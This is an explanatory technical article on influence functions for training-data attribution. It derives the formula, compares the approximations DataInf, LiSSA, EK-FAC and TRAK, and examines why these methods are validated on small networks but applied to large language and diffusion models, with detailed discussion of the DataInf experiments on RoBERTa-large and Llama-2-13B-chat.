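# Influence functions tested on small networks, and whether the results hold for large language and diffusion models

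## What an influence score estimates and what it can be checked against

An influence function is a statistical formula that estimates how a fitted model would change if one of its data points carried slightly more or less weight. Statisticians developed it in the 1970s, largely to find the points that most affect a regression. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it to modern machine learning, applying it to image classifiers and spam filters. The direct way to measure a training example's effect is to delete it and retrain the model, which takes a full training run per example, whereas the formula requires only the model already trained.

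Researchers now apply influence functions to very large models. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, scored training text for language models of up to 52 billion parameters. Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*, scored the examples used to fine-tune Llama-2-13B-chat, a chat model, and Stable Diffusion v1.5, an image generator. They compared their approximation with a fuller calculation only on RoBERTa-large, a much smaller language model, because the fuller calculation required too much computation for the other two. Many papers likewise check a method on a small model and then apply it to a large one. Whether the small check is a reason to trust the large model's scores depends first on which quantities the researchers compared.

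### The formula in three steps

Training adjusts a model's parameters $\theta$ (in a neural network, its weights) to lower the average loss over $N$ examples, $J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i L(z_i, \theta)$, where $L(z_i, \theta)$ measures how badly the model does on example $z_i$. Suppose training has reached the minimum, $\theta^*$, and we want to know how much a training example $z$ contributed to a query $q$, which is a test example or a generated output. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) gives the following derivation.

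First, downweight $z$ by a small amount $\epsilon$ and let the minimum move:

$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; J(\theta) - \epsilon L(z, \theta)$$

At $\epsilon = 0$ this is the original model. At $\epsilon = 1/N$ the example has gone from the sum entirely.

Second, differentiate. The slope at a minimum is zero, so $\nabla J(\theta(\epsilon)) - \epsilon \nabla L(z, \theta(\epsilon)) = 0$ for every small $\epsilon$. Taking the derivative with respect to $\epsilon$ at $\epsilon = 0$ gives

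$$H \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = \nabla L(z, \theta^*), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta^*)$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The formula then extends this rate of change in a straight line from $\epsilon = 0$ to $\epsilon = 1/N$. If the formula's other assumptions hold, only this linear extrapolation can introduce error.

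Third, apply the chain rule to turn a change in parameters into a change in the loss on the query:

$$L(q, \theta_{-z}) - L(q, \theta^*) \approx \frac{1}{N} \nabla L(q, \theta^*)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta^*)$$

The right-hand side is the influence score. With this sign, a positive score means that removing $z$ would raise the loss on the query, so $z$ was helping. Koh and Liang upweight the example instead, which puts a minus sign in front, and many papers leave out the $1/N$.

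The dot product of the two gradients alone measures similarity. It is large when a step that improves the model on $z$ also improves it on $q$. The inverse Hessian corrects for the rest of the training set. Where the loss curves sharply, moving the parameters would quickly raise the loss on the other examples, so removing $z$ moves them less than the same gradient would in a flat direction. Koh and Liang show the size of this correction on a logistic regression that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the Hessian, every training image with the query's label was scored as helpful and every image of the other digit as harmful, although many of the images that are actually harmful have the query's label.

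### A worked example, and two kinds of correlation

Suppose a model with a single parameter $\theta$ and the loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$ is fitted to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6. The best $\theta$ is their mean, 3. The gradient for a point $z$ is $3 - z$ and the Hessian is 1, so the formula predicts that removing $z$ moves the mean by $(3 - z)/4$. Removing 6 should therefore move it by −0.75, to 2.25, but the actual mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

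The table repeats this for all four points and adds a query with the value 5, whose loss is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - 5)^2$.

| Value removed | Predicted change in mean | True change in mean | Predicted change in query loss | True change in query loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.50 | +0.67 | −1.00 | −1.11 |
| 2 | +0.25 | +0.33 | −0.50 | −0.61 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | −0.75 | −1.00 | +1.50 | +2.50 |

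Every predicted change in the mean is a quarter too small, except for the point 3, where the predicted and true changes are both zero. The formula still divides by the curvature of four examples when only three are left. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that in linear regression the true change equals the estimate divided by one minus the point's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly a point affects the fit at that point. All four points here have a leverage of 1/4, so each true change is 4/3 of the estimate. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) finds the same underestimation in logistic regression, and it gets worse as the number of parameters approaches or exceeds the number of examples. The paper's remedy is to recompute the Hessian without the removed point, which gives exactly 2 in the example above.

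Papers usually report the fit between predicted and true changes as a correlation. The Pearson correlation of predictions $a_i$ and true values $b_i$ is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(b_i - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2 \, \sum_i (b_i - \bar b)^2}}$$

The Pearson correlation equals 1 when the pairs lie on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie on a falling one, and is near 0 when there is no linear relation. How steep the line is and where it crosses the axis don't affect the value. The correlation between the second and third columns of the table is therefore exactly 1, even though the magnitudes are wrong. Adding 10 to every prediction would make half the signs wrong too, but the correlation would still be 1.

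The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the values' ranks. It equals 1 whenever the predictions put the examples in the right order. For the query loss in the table, the Pearson correlation is about 0.995 and the Spearman correlation is 1, but the prediction for point 6, the most important point, is 40% too small.

A constant factor of 4/3 doesn't change the ranking, but the factor is constant only because the four points have equal leverage. Hu and colleagues give a small regression in which the formula ranks one point first, although removing a different point, the one with the highest leverage, changes the prediction most. They warn that estimates can correlate well with the true effects overall and still mislead for extreme examples. This is a problem because people who use influence scores mostly look at the top of the list.

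### Where neural networks break the derivation

The derivation assumes that there is a single optimum to follow as $\epsilon$ changes, that training has reached it, and that the Hessian has an inverse. These assumptions hold for the mean and for logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, but a neural network typically violates all three.

A network with more parameters than training examples can usually fit them equally well in many ways, and Bae and colleagues stress that the starting point and the course of training decide which of these solutions it reaches. "The model without $z$" could therefore refer to many different models. Developers also usually stop training before convergence, partly because of the cost and partly to avoid overfitting. The slope at the final weights is then not zero, but the second step of the derivation assumes that it is. Even the 2,616-parameter image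 network in Koh and Liang's paper had not converged after 500,000 training steps.

The third problem is inverting the Hessian, which requires dividing by each of its eigenvalues, the curvatures of the loss along its principal directions. A zero eigenvalue makes the inverse undefined, one near zero makes the score extremely large, and a negative one flips the sign of that direction's contribution. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) takes the strict view that the classical influence function is undefined for deep networks because their Hessians are not invertible.

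Practitioners use two repairs, usually together. Damping adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal of the Hessian, and so to every eigenvalue. This makes the zero eigenvalues positive, but a strongly negative one can stay negative. The second repair replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which treats the network's outputs as a linear function of the parameters near the current weights and keeps only the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs. It is $G = J^\top H_y J$, where $J$ here is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters and $H_y$ is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the outputs. If the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are, $G$ has no negative eigenvalues, so $G + \lambda I$ has an inverse for any positive $\lambda$.

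Damping makes the score computable, but it doesn't address the many optima or the unfinished training, and it changes what the score estimates. Bae and colleagues point out that it acts as a penalty on moving away from the present weights, which no one applies when retraining a model. In the example of the mean, damping with $\lambda = 1$ halves every prediction, so the predicted change in the mean from removing 6 is only −0.375, though the correlation is still 1. In a model with many parameters, damping can reorder the examples, because it shrinks the flat directions more than the steep ones. With a very large $\lambda$, the Hessian no longer affects the ranking, which becomes that of the plain dot product of gradients.

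### Shortcuts for the inverse

A model with $p$ parameters has a Hessian with $p^2$ entries, so no one inverts it directly for a large network. The methods tested in the literature differ mainly in how they avoid direct inversion.

- Gradient similarity leaves the Hessian out and takes the dot product or cosine of the training and query gradients; Kwon and colleagues call it Hessian-free.
- LiSSA starts from the query gradient and repeats a cheap update, each time on a small sample of the training data, until the result settles near the inverse Hessian times that gradient.
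- DataInf averages the inverses of many simple matrices in place of inverting their average, which gives a closed formula.
- EK-FAC approximates the Gauss-Newton Hessian layer by layer as a product of two small matrices and then corrects the eigenvalues; without the correction the method is K-FAC.
- TRAK linearizes the model, compresses the gradients by random projection and often averages over several trained models.

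### Five reference values

To test any of these scores, a researcher needs a second number to set beside them, the reference value. The literature uses five.

The most readily available reference is exact influence, the damped formula computed without a further shortcut for the inverse. Despite the name, Kwon and colleagues' version relies on approximations. Its matrix is damped, ignores all interaction between layers, and uses products of training gradients in place of second derivatives. Grosse and colleagues note that a matrix built this way, from the actual training labels, has less favourable properties than one built from labels sampled from the model's own predictions. Exact influence is still useful as a reference, but a high correlation with it shows only that a shortcut reproduces the formula, and leaves open whether the formula matches anything that would happen in training. *MathaMAGICal*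 (2026), a paper on tracing how a model acquires a capability, uses "exact influence function" for a different quantity, the derivative taken through the whole training run.

Bae and colleagues proposed the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), the parameters reached when one example is downweighted while the model is held close to its present weights and predictions. Computing it requires running an optimization, so it includes the nonlinear part of the true response, which the linear formula misses. But its definition also includes damping and allows for a model that has not finished training. The damped Gauss-Newton formula is the first-order approximation of the PBRF, so the two should agree when the changes are small. Grosse and colleagues, who use the PBRF to validate EK-FAC, say they do not examine how well the PBRF captures the training phenomena they ultimately care about.

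Most readers take an influence score to estimate the effect of leave-one-out retraining, which means deleting the example, training again, and measuring the change. A cold start retrains from the original initialization, while a warm start continues from the finished weights, and for a network with many optima the two can reach different ones. Removing one example among thousands changes a model very little, and a new random seed or data order may change it more. *MathaMAGICal* describes the usual solution, which is to fix the initialization and the data order so that the output varies only with the data.

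Removing many examples at once produces a larger effect to measure, which is why researchers retrain on random subsets. They usually summarize the results with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), a rank correlation between summed influence scores and the outputs of the retrained models. Summing assumes that the effects of single examples add up, and often they do not. In the worked example, removing one of the four numbers changes the mean by 4/3 of the predicted amount, and removing any two changes it by twice the summed prediction. The correlation across the six possible pairs is again exactly 1, because every prediction is too small by the same factor. Rubinstein and Hopkins removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data from logistic regressions on images, text and audio, and found that influence functions typically underestimated the effect. Near-duplicates are a harder problem than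 an error by a common factor. Deleting one of them changes little because the other remains, and Hu and colleagues prove that in linear regression deleting all copies of a point has a larger effect than the single effects added together, with no upper limit on the ratio. For these reasons they question additive measures such as the LDS. However, *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) reports a striking correlation between predicted and actual group effects on real data, and leaves the explanation open.

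The fifth reference value comes from labelled or planted examples, which are training data that a researcher already knows to be relevant or has tampered with. The test is whether they get high scores. Koh and Liang flipped the labels of 10% of the emails in a spam dataset, then inspected them in order of each email's influence on itself. This repaired the dataset with fewer inspections than starting from the emails with the highest loss. Such tests are easy to interpret and need no retraining, but they don't measure what removing an example would do, because a label only records what the example contains. For instance, a planted example should get a low score if the model never learned from it. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, guard against this problem by training a second language model without the labelled sentences and checking that the behaviour being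 studied disappears. They also point out that a high score may come from some other feature that the training sentence shares with the query.

### The same scores against different references

The same influence scores can look useless or nearly perfect depending on which of these references they are compared with. Bae and colleagues trained a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network of fully connected layers, on a tenth of a standard set of handwritten digits. They removed random training examples one at a time, twenty in all according to their general protocol, and compared the influence scores with three reference values. The Pearson correlation was −0.55 with retraining from a cold start, 0.22 with retraining from a warm start, and 0.98 with the PBRF.

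The choice of correlation coefficient also matters. For the cold start, the Spearman correlation was 0.01, so the Pearson correlation of −0.55 presumably comes from a few extreme points. For LeNet, a small convolutional network (CNN) for images, the agreement with the PBRF was 0.93 by Pearson but only 0.52 by Spearman. Such gaps are a particular concern for language models, where Grosse and colleagues found that influence scores have a heavy tail. A few very large values can produce a high Pearson correlation even when the remaining scores are poorly ranked.

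*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares two quantities in a logistic regression: the effect of one gradient step on an example, which underlies gradient similarity, and the inverse-Hessian response, which underlies influence functions. The model has a single optimum, so the many optima of neural networks cannot explain the results, and Li and colleagues could compute each quantity accurately. The two rankings were nearly uncorrelated because the quantities are different, not because of approximation error. The paper concludes that an estimator should be compared with a reference that has the same definition before anyone counts a disagreement as a failure. A high correlation also has no meaning until its author names the reference value.

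## What each check costs, and why papers use small networks

Of the five reference values, only labels still take little compute as a model grows. Exact influence requires a matrix whose size grows with the square of the number of parameters. The PBRF and both kinds of retraining require a new optimization for every example or subset tested. These compute requirements are the main reason, though not the only one, that the evidence comes from small networks.

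### The cost of exact influence and the PBRF

Storing the Hessian at 4 bytes per entry takes 0.4 gigabytes for a network with 10,000 parameters, which fits on a laptop. A million parameters need 4 terabytes. Seven billion, the size of a small modern language model, need about 200 exabytes, or 200 million terabytes. The time to invert the matrix grows even faster, because inversion takes roughly $p^3$ operations for $p$ parameters. A processor that performs $10^{14}$ operations a second would need about three hours for the million-parameter matrix and about a hundred million years for the seven-billion-parameter one.

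Kwon and colleagues ignore the interaction between layers, which leaves one smaller matrix per layer. But if the 7 billion parameters are split equally among 32 layers, each layer's matrix still takes up about 190 petabytes.

Computing the true Hessian therefore requires a tiny network. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, computed it only for networks trained on Iris, a dataset of flower measurements. One of these networks had a single hidden layer of five units, for a total of 43 parameters.

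The PBRF avoids the large matrix but requires a separate optimization for each training example. Grosse and colleagues used 500 training examples in each of their tests. They could run the optimization until it converged on small image and regression networks, but they could not be confident of solving it accurately for an 810-million-parameter language model, so they approximated the answer with many training steps. They did not try the check on their larger models.

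### The cost of retraining

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, a study of grammar learning, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 67 million parameters on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. One run took between 13 and 27 hours on a single H100, a data-centre GPU, with a median of 23. Leave-one-out retraining for every sentence would take about 56 million GPU-hours, or some 6,400 years on one GPU.

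Instead, they removed whole groups of sentences, up to 60,000 at a time. This required training 270 models, which took about 5,700 GPU-hours, and they say that the same validation at a larger scale would be infeasible on their budget. The compute needed for a training step grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so the same 270 runs with a 7-billion-parameter model would take about 600,000 GPU-hours. This estimate assumes the same small corpus, but models of that size normally train on far more text.

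Researchers who do leave out single examples usually save computation by testing only a few examples and continuing training from the finished weights. For ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs, Basu and colleagues took the 50 highest-scoring training images for each of two test images. Each retraining lasted two epochs (passes through the data), about 5% of the original training time, so fifty retrainings took about as much computation as two and a half full runs. Such a test does not show whether the other 1.2 million images are ranked correctly.

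With random subsets, the number of runs no longer depends on the number of training examples. In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) trained five models on each of 100 random halves of the training set, for 500 runs per dataset. They estimate that between 100 and 500 models are enough for a stable LDS. The same models can be reused for every query and attribution method, and Park and colleagues averaged over 2,000 queries. In *The Journey, Not the Destination*, Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023) also used 100 subsets, with five models per subset, for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

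Georgiev and colleagues also ran a more direct test, in which they removed the training images that scored highest for one generated image and retrained the model. The retrained models can't be reused for other generated images, so testing 50 images at three removal sizes requires 150 retrained models per attribution method.

Training a small image classifier five hundred times is affordable, but doing the same with a large language model would cost hundreds of times what the developer paid to train it once. Those runs only check the scores. Datamodels, a method that estimates the scores themselves using random subsets of the training data, may need tens or even hundreds of thousands of trained models, according to Park and colleagues.

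Checking influence scores against class labels takes almost no compute by comparison. For each text task on Llama-2-13B-chat, Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned the model on ten classes with 90 examples each, then checked whether the examples from the query's class received the most helpful scores. They call such tests proxies and list the shortage of quantitative measures as a limitation of their evaluation.

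### One example's effect disappears into the noise

Even with unlimited computing, the results of leave-one-out retraining would become harder to interpret as datasets grow. In a dataset of $N$ examples, each has a weight of $1/N$ in the average loss, so its effect on a query shrinks roughly as $1/N$. Results also vary between runs with different random seeds. Park and colleagues point out that no training example explains this variation, and there is no reason to expect it to shrink as fast as $1/N$.

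A short calculation shows how quickly this becomes a problem. Suppose that removing an example changes the query loss by $\delta$, and that the loss varies between otherwise identical runs with standard deviation $\sigma$. Someone who averages $R$ runs with the example and $R$ runs without it gets a difference with a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/R}$. Bringing that down to half of $\delta$ takes

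$$R = \frac{8\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs on each side. With $\sigma = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, $R$ is 200. If the dataset becomes ten times larger, $\delta$ falls to about 0.001 and $R$ rises to 20,000. The number of repetitions grows with the square of the dataset, on top of the higher cost of each run. Fixing the initialization and the data order, as Dai and colleagues did, lowers $\sigma$ and so reduces the bill.

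Basu and colleagues ran into a related problem on ImageNet. They trained their already trained ResNet-50, which has 25.5 million parameters, for two more epochs without removing any images. The loss fell by 0.679 on one of two test images and rose by 0.066 on the other. They concluded that such changes can outweigh the effect of removing one image among 1.2 million, and suggested measuring the influence of groups of images instead.

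Grosse and colleagues call leave-one-out retraining "prohibitively expensive" for their models. They also avoided it because they agree with Bae and colleagues that it is a poor match for what influence functions approximate. On that view, a bigger budget would not have given them the comparison they wanted.

### Closed data and borrowed test beds

Computing an influence score requires the model's weights and the gradients of its training examples. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish the full training data of their commercial models, so outsiders can't compute those models' scores, let alone check them.

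Grosse and colleagues worked at Anthropic and could search the pretraining data, but they used research models distinct from those behind Claude, the company's commercial assistant. Many of their queries were answers from an AI assistant that ran on a larger model than any for which they computed influence scores. Because the patterns of influence changed a lot with model size, they were not sure how far their conclusions applied to that larger model.

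Fine-tuning avoids part of this problem because the researcher supplies the data. Kwon and colleagues knew every example they used to fine-tune Llama-2-13B-chat, but their scores cover only those examples, not the 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) used to pretrain the model.

Papers also use small networks partly because earlier papers did. Basu and colleagues reused the small CNN from Koh and Liang's paper, along with its tenth of the handwritten digits and its retraining method. Georgiev and colleagues reused the LDS and the subset design, and one of their two datasets, CIFAR-10, was among those Park and colleagues had used to test TRAK. Dai and colleagues copied the architecture, corpus and training settings of an earlier study of grammar. Reusing a test makes it easier to compare a new method with an old one, but it also means that a network chosen because it needed little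 compute can remain the standard long after larger ones have become practical.

### Checked size and applied size

The table compares the largest model for which each paper computed a reference value with the largest model it scored. The reference value may come from retraining, the PBRF or exact influence. mT5-small is a multilingual language model, and MS COCO is a collection of captioned photographs.

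| Paper | Largest model with a computed reference value | Largest model scored | Check on the largest model scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues | ResNet-50, 25.5 million parameters (retraining without one example) | The same | The same |
| Dai and colleagues | Language model, 67 million (retraining without groups of sentences) | The same | The same |
| Park and colleagues | mT5-small, 300 million (fine-tuning again without the top-scoring texts) | The same | The same |
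| Georgiev and colleagues | Diffusion model trained on MS COCO (retraining on random subsets and without the top-scoring images) | The same | The same |
| Kwon and colleagues | RoBERTa-large, 355 million (exact influence) | Llama-2-13B-chat, 13 billion | Class labels |
| Grosse and colleagues | Language model, 810 million (PBRF) | Language model, 52 billion | Reading the top-scoring texts |

The four papers that retrained their models computed influence scores only for models small enough to retrain. The two that scored models with billions of parameters did no retraining and checked their scores on smaller models. The scored model is 37 times as large as the checked one in Kwon and colleagues' paper, and 64 times as large in Grosse and colleagues'. To trust the scores on the larger model, a reader has to assume that the agreement found on the smaller one also holds for the larger one.

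Grosse and colleagues report that the largest models previously scored with influence functions were image models with 300 million parameters. To score a model with 52 billion, they had to limit the computation, so they computed influence only over the parameters of the MLP layers and searched only a fraction of the pretraining data.

### RoBERTa-large is smaller than it looks

Kwon and colleagues' exact calculation for RoBERTa-large covered fewer than the model's 355 million parameters. They fine-tuned the model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices. For a frozen $d \times d$ matrix $W$, LoRA uses $W + BA$, where $B$ is $d \times r$, $A$ is $r \times d$, and the rank $r$ is a small number chosen by the researcher. Training then changes $2dr$ parameters instead of $d^2$, and the influence calculation covers only the trained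 parameters.

Kwon and colleagues applied LoRA to every value matrix, one of the matrices in each attention layer. RoBERTa-large has 24 such layers with $d = 1{,}024$, so the number of LoRA parameters is

$$24 \times 2 \times 1{,}024 \times r = 49{,}152\,r$$

Kwon and colleagues computed exact influence for ranks 1, 2 and 4, which give 49,152, 98,304 and 196,608 parameters, excluding the classifier on top. The largest is about 0.06% of the model. The smallest is close to the size of LeNet, a small image network with 44,000 parameters according to Basu and colleagues. The gradients still pass through the whole pretrained network, so the two are comparable only in the number of parameters in the influence formula. At rank 8, the exact calculation took more than 18 hours for one dataset on one GPU, and Kwon and colleagues left it out.

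The same count for Llama-2-13B-chat explains why they did not attempt exact influence there. The model has 40 layers with $d = 5{,}120$, and they used rank 8 on every query and value matrix. This gives about 6.6 million LoRA parameters, 33 times as many as in the largest exact calculation on RoBERTa-large. If each small LoRA matrix forms its own block of the Hessian, a block covers 40,960 parameters, compared with 4,096 for the rank-4 RoBERTa-large. It therefore takes a hundred times the memory to store and about a thousand times the work to invert.

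Retraining is more feasible for fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning sets can be very small. For one of their tasks with Stable Diffusion v1.5, Kwon and colleagues used three training images of each of 31 subjects, 93 images in all. A complete leave-one-out test would have taken 93 fine-tuning runs of 10,000 steps each, and more if the runs were repeated to average out noise. Each image in such a small set also carries far more weight than a single photograph in ImageNet, so its effect should be easier to measure. Kwon and colleagues relied on class labels for this task too.

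## Checking an approximation against exact influence: RoBERTa-large

On RoBERTa-large, Kwon and colleagues could compare their approximation, DataInf, with exact influence, and on one dataset the correlation between them was 0.64. How much this supports their results on larger models depends on what causes DataInf's error and whether exact influence is the right quantity to approximate.

### How DataInf avoids the inversion

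Take one layer with $d$ trainable parameters, and let $g_i$ be the gradient of training example $i$ in that layer. Exact influence requires the inverse of an average, and DataInf replaces it with an average of inverses:

$$\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} g_i g_i^\top + \lambda I\Big)^{-1} \approx \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \big(g_i g_i^\top + \lambda I\big)^{-1}$$

Each matrix on the right is easy to invert, because $g_i g_i^\top$ has curvature only along $g_i$. The inverse is $1/(\lambda + \|g_i\|^2)$ along $g_i$ and $1/\lambda$ in every other direction. The Sherman-Morrison formula expresses this as

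$$\big(g_i g_i^\top + \lambda I\big)^{-1} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(I - \frac{g_i g_i^\top}{\lambda + \|g_i\|^2}\right)$$

Substituting this into the influence formula and adding up the layers gives the score of training example $k$ for a query with gradient $v$:

$$\sum_{\text{layers}} \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(v^\top g_k - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{(v^\top g_i)(g_i^\top g_k)}{\lambda + \|g_i\|^2}\right)$$

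Only dot products of gradients remain to be computed. The computation per layer grows as $nd$, compared with $nd^2 + d^3$ for exact influence, and the memory grows as $d$ instead of $d^2$.

The swap introduces an error even with a single parameter. Suppose two training examples have gradients 1 and 3, and the damping is 1. The average squared gradient is 5, so the true damped inverse is 1/6, or about 0.17. DataInf averages 1/(1 + 1) and 1/(9 + 1), which gives 0.3. Every score is 1.8 times too large, but the ranking is still right.

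With two parameters, DataInf can rank examples differently from exact influence. Take four training examples with gradients (1, 0), (3, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 2), damping 1, and a query with gradient (2, 3). Gradient similarity gives the second and third examples the same score, 6. Exact influence gives them 1.71 and 2.00, so the third ranks higher, but DataInf gives them 3.90 and 3.60, which reverses the order.

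The first term in the brackets of DataInf's formula is gradient similarity for that layer. The second term reduces the weight of directions that many training gradients share. The fractions $\|g_i\|^2/(\lambda + \|g_i\|^2)$ are all below 1, so the reductions across all directions in a layer add up to less than 1. At most nine directions can therefore lose 10% or more of their weight, even in a layer with thousands of parameters. DataInf thus computes gradient similarity, but rescales each layer by $1/\lambda$ and reduces the weight of a few shared directions. Kwon and colleagues did not test how much each of these two changes contributes.

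### The error bound and why it favours LoRA

Kwon and colleagues prove that if the entries of the gradients are bounded, the difference between the two sides of the approximation has a spectral norm (its largest stretching factor) of at most

$$\frac{2M^2 d^2}{\lambda^3}$$

where $M$ is a constant that depends on the size of the gradients. The bound grows with the square of the number of parameters in the layer, which is why they recommend DataInf for LoRA. A full value matrix in RoBERTa-large has about a million parameters, but a rank-1 LoRA matrix has only 1,024, so the bound is about a million times smaller if $M$ and $\lambda$ stay the same.

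The bound is usually far too loose to guarantee a small error. In the one-parameter example, the actual error is 0.13, but the bound is 32 even before the last simplifications in the proof. Kwon and colleagues themselves say it may be pessimistic. The bound is a reason to expect larger errors in larger layers, but it can't predict a correlation.

### Correlations on four text tasks

Kwon and colleagues used four two-class tasks from GLUE, a collection of English-language tests. The model decides whether two sentences (MRPC) or two questions (QQP) mean the same thing, whether a text is positive or negative (SST-2), or whether one sentence follows from another (WNLI). They flipped the labels of a random 20% of the training examples and fine-tuned RoBERTa-large for ten epochs at LoRA ranks 1, 2 and 4. SST-2 and QQP had 4,500 training examples each.

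Kwon and colleagues then used DataInf, gradient similarity and LiSSA to score every training example for its effect on the average loss over a validation set. They computed the Pearson correlation of each method's scores with exact influence. All the methods that need damping used the same value, a tenth of the layer's average squared gradient entry. The results cover 20 independent runs. They left out EK-FAC, which they considered hard to adapt to LoRA and for which they found no public code.

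On MRPC at rank 1, the correlation was 0.64 for DataInf, 0.50 for gradient similarity and 0.45 for LiSSA. DataInf also had the highest correlation on the other datasets and ranks, and when the researchers repeated the experiment without flipped labels. Correlations generally fell as the rank rose, which is consistent with the error bound.

DataInf is clearly the best of the three, but a Pearson correlation of 0.64 with the exact scores is not close agreement. A straight line fitted to the DataInf scores would account for 41% of the variance in the exact scores (0.64 squared), compared with 25% for gradient similarity. The correlation also does not measure how many of the top examples in the exact ranking DataInf would find.

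### Why LiSSA did worse than no Hessian at all

LiSSA aims at the same inverse as exact influence and should reach it with enough steps, so its last place needs an explanation. Kwon and colleagues ran it for ten steps of the update

$$r \leftarrow v + \big(I - (G + \lambda I)\big)\, r$$

where $G$ is the average of the matrices $g_i g_i^\top$. They note that convergence is guaranteed when no eigenvalue of $G + \lambda I$ exceeds 1. In the one-parameter example, $G + \lambda$ is 6. With $v = 1$ and a starting value of 1, the update produces −4, 21 and −104, moving further from 1/6 each time.

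The usual remedy is to multiply each correction by a step size $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the same example gives 0.5, 0.3, 0.22 and 0.19, and approaches 1/6. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* why this is slow in a neural network. To guarantee convergence, $\alpha$ must be smaller than one divided by the sum of the largest eigenvalue and the damping, so the steepest direction limits the step size for all the others. The flat directions then need many steps, often thousands in total. The best step size varied from 0.01 to 1 across the four datasets for which they report it.

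Wang and colleagues show that stopping LiSSA after $J$ steps is roughly equivalent to adding $1/(\alpha J)$ to the damping. With $\alpha = 0.001$ and ten steps, the extra damping is 100, which can be large enough to make the Hessian irrelevant. On the larger models, Kwon and colleagues found that LiSSA produced invalid values in some runs, and after they rescaled the gradients to stabilize it, its results matched those of gradient similarity. Early stopping would explain this match, because rescaling makes every eigenvalue small, so ten steps barely move the result away from the query gradient. The correlation of 0.45 therefore applies to ten steps of LiSSA without tuning, and a longer run could have given a very different value.

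### Wrong labels, and a doubt about exact influence

Over the four datasets, DataInf was on average 5.5 times faster than LiSSA and about 1,150 times faster than exact influence, though gradient similarity was faster than DataInf. On QQP, for example, scoring 4,500 training examples took 13 seconds with DataInf, 70 seconds with LiSSA and 11,279 seconds (just over three hours) with exact influence.

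Kwon and colleagues also tested whether the scores could find the flipped labels. They measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled example gets a more harmful score than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. DataInf did much better than gradient similarity and LiSSA on all four datasets. It did about as well as exact influence, and sometimes better.

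DataInf does not usually do worse than the exact influence it approximates, which suggests that exact influence is not the ideal here. Kwon and colleagues offer two explanations. First, exact influence was not designed to find wrong labels, and a correctly labelled but ambiguous example can also have a large influence. Second, the damping may have harmed the exact scores, a question they leave to later work.

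Another possible cause is the matrix, which Kwon and colleagues build from the gradients of the recorded labels. Sindlinger and colleagues note that such a matrix only loosely approximates the Hessian near the optimum, and wrong labels can make the mismatch worse. Suppose a two-class model gives an example's true class a probability of 0.9. The curvature of the loss with respect to the model's output is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, whichever label the dataset records. The squared gradient is 0.01 if the label is correct and 0.81 if it is wrong. If 20% of the labels are wrong and the model treats every example this way, the mislabelled examples account for 95% of the sum of squared gradients but only 20% of the curvature. Inverting the matrix then suppresses the directions in which mislabelled examples pull the model. DataInf can suppress only a few directions per layer, which may be why it sometimes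 finds wrong labels more easily.

Methods can also do equally well on a task while disagreeing about most of the ranking of the training examples. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models*, compared 12 attribution methods on seven language models fine-tuned with LoRA. The scores agreed only moderately, even among methods that use the same kind of information, such as gradients. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that methods perform similarly on practical tasks because they agree about which of two examples matters more, even though they don't agree on the ranking of the whole training set. The study compares methods with one another, so it can't show which is right.

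In an appendix to the DataInf paper, Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large again on only the 70% of examples that each method scored as most helpful, and measured its accuracy. Selecting examples with DataInf gave higher accuracy than selecting them with gradient similarity or LiSSA on most datasets, and higher accuracy than using the full training set on all but MRPC. Because 20% of the labels were wrong, a method that finds wrong labels will do well here even if its scores don't predict the effect of removing a particular example. The experiment did not include exact influence, so the paper never compares exact scores with the results of retraining.

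### From exact influence to class labels

For the larger models, Kwon and colleagues used class labels, where a class is, for example, one type of arithmetic problem or one drawing style. The AUC is the probability that a random training example from the test example's class scores higher than a random one from another class. If the test example's class has n training examples, recall is the share of the n highest-scoring training examples that belong to that class.

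| Task and model | Gradient similarity: AUC, recall | DataInf: AUC, recall | Recall by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence transformations, Llama-2-13B-chat | 0.999, 0.985 | 1.000, 0.997 | 0.10 |
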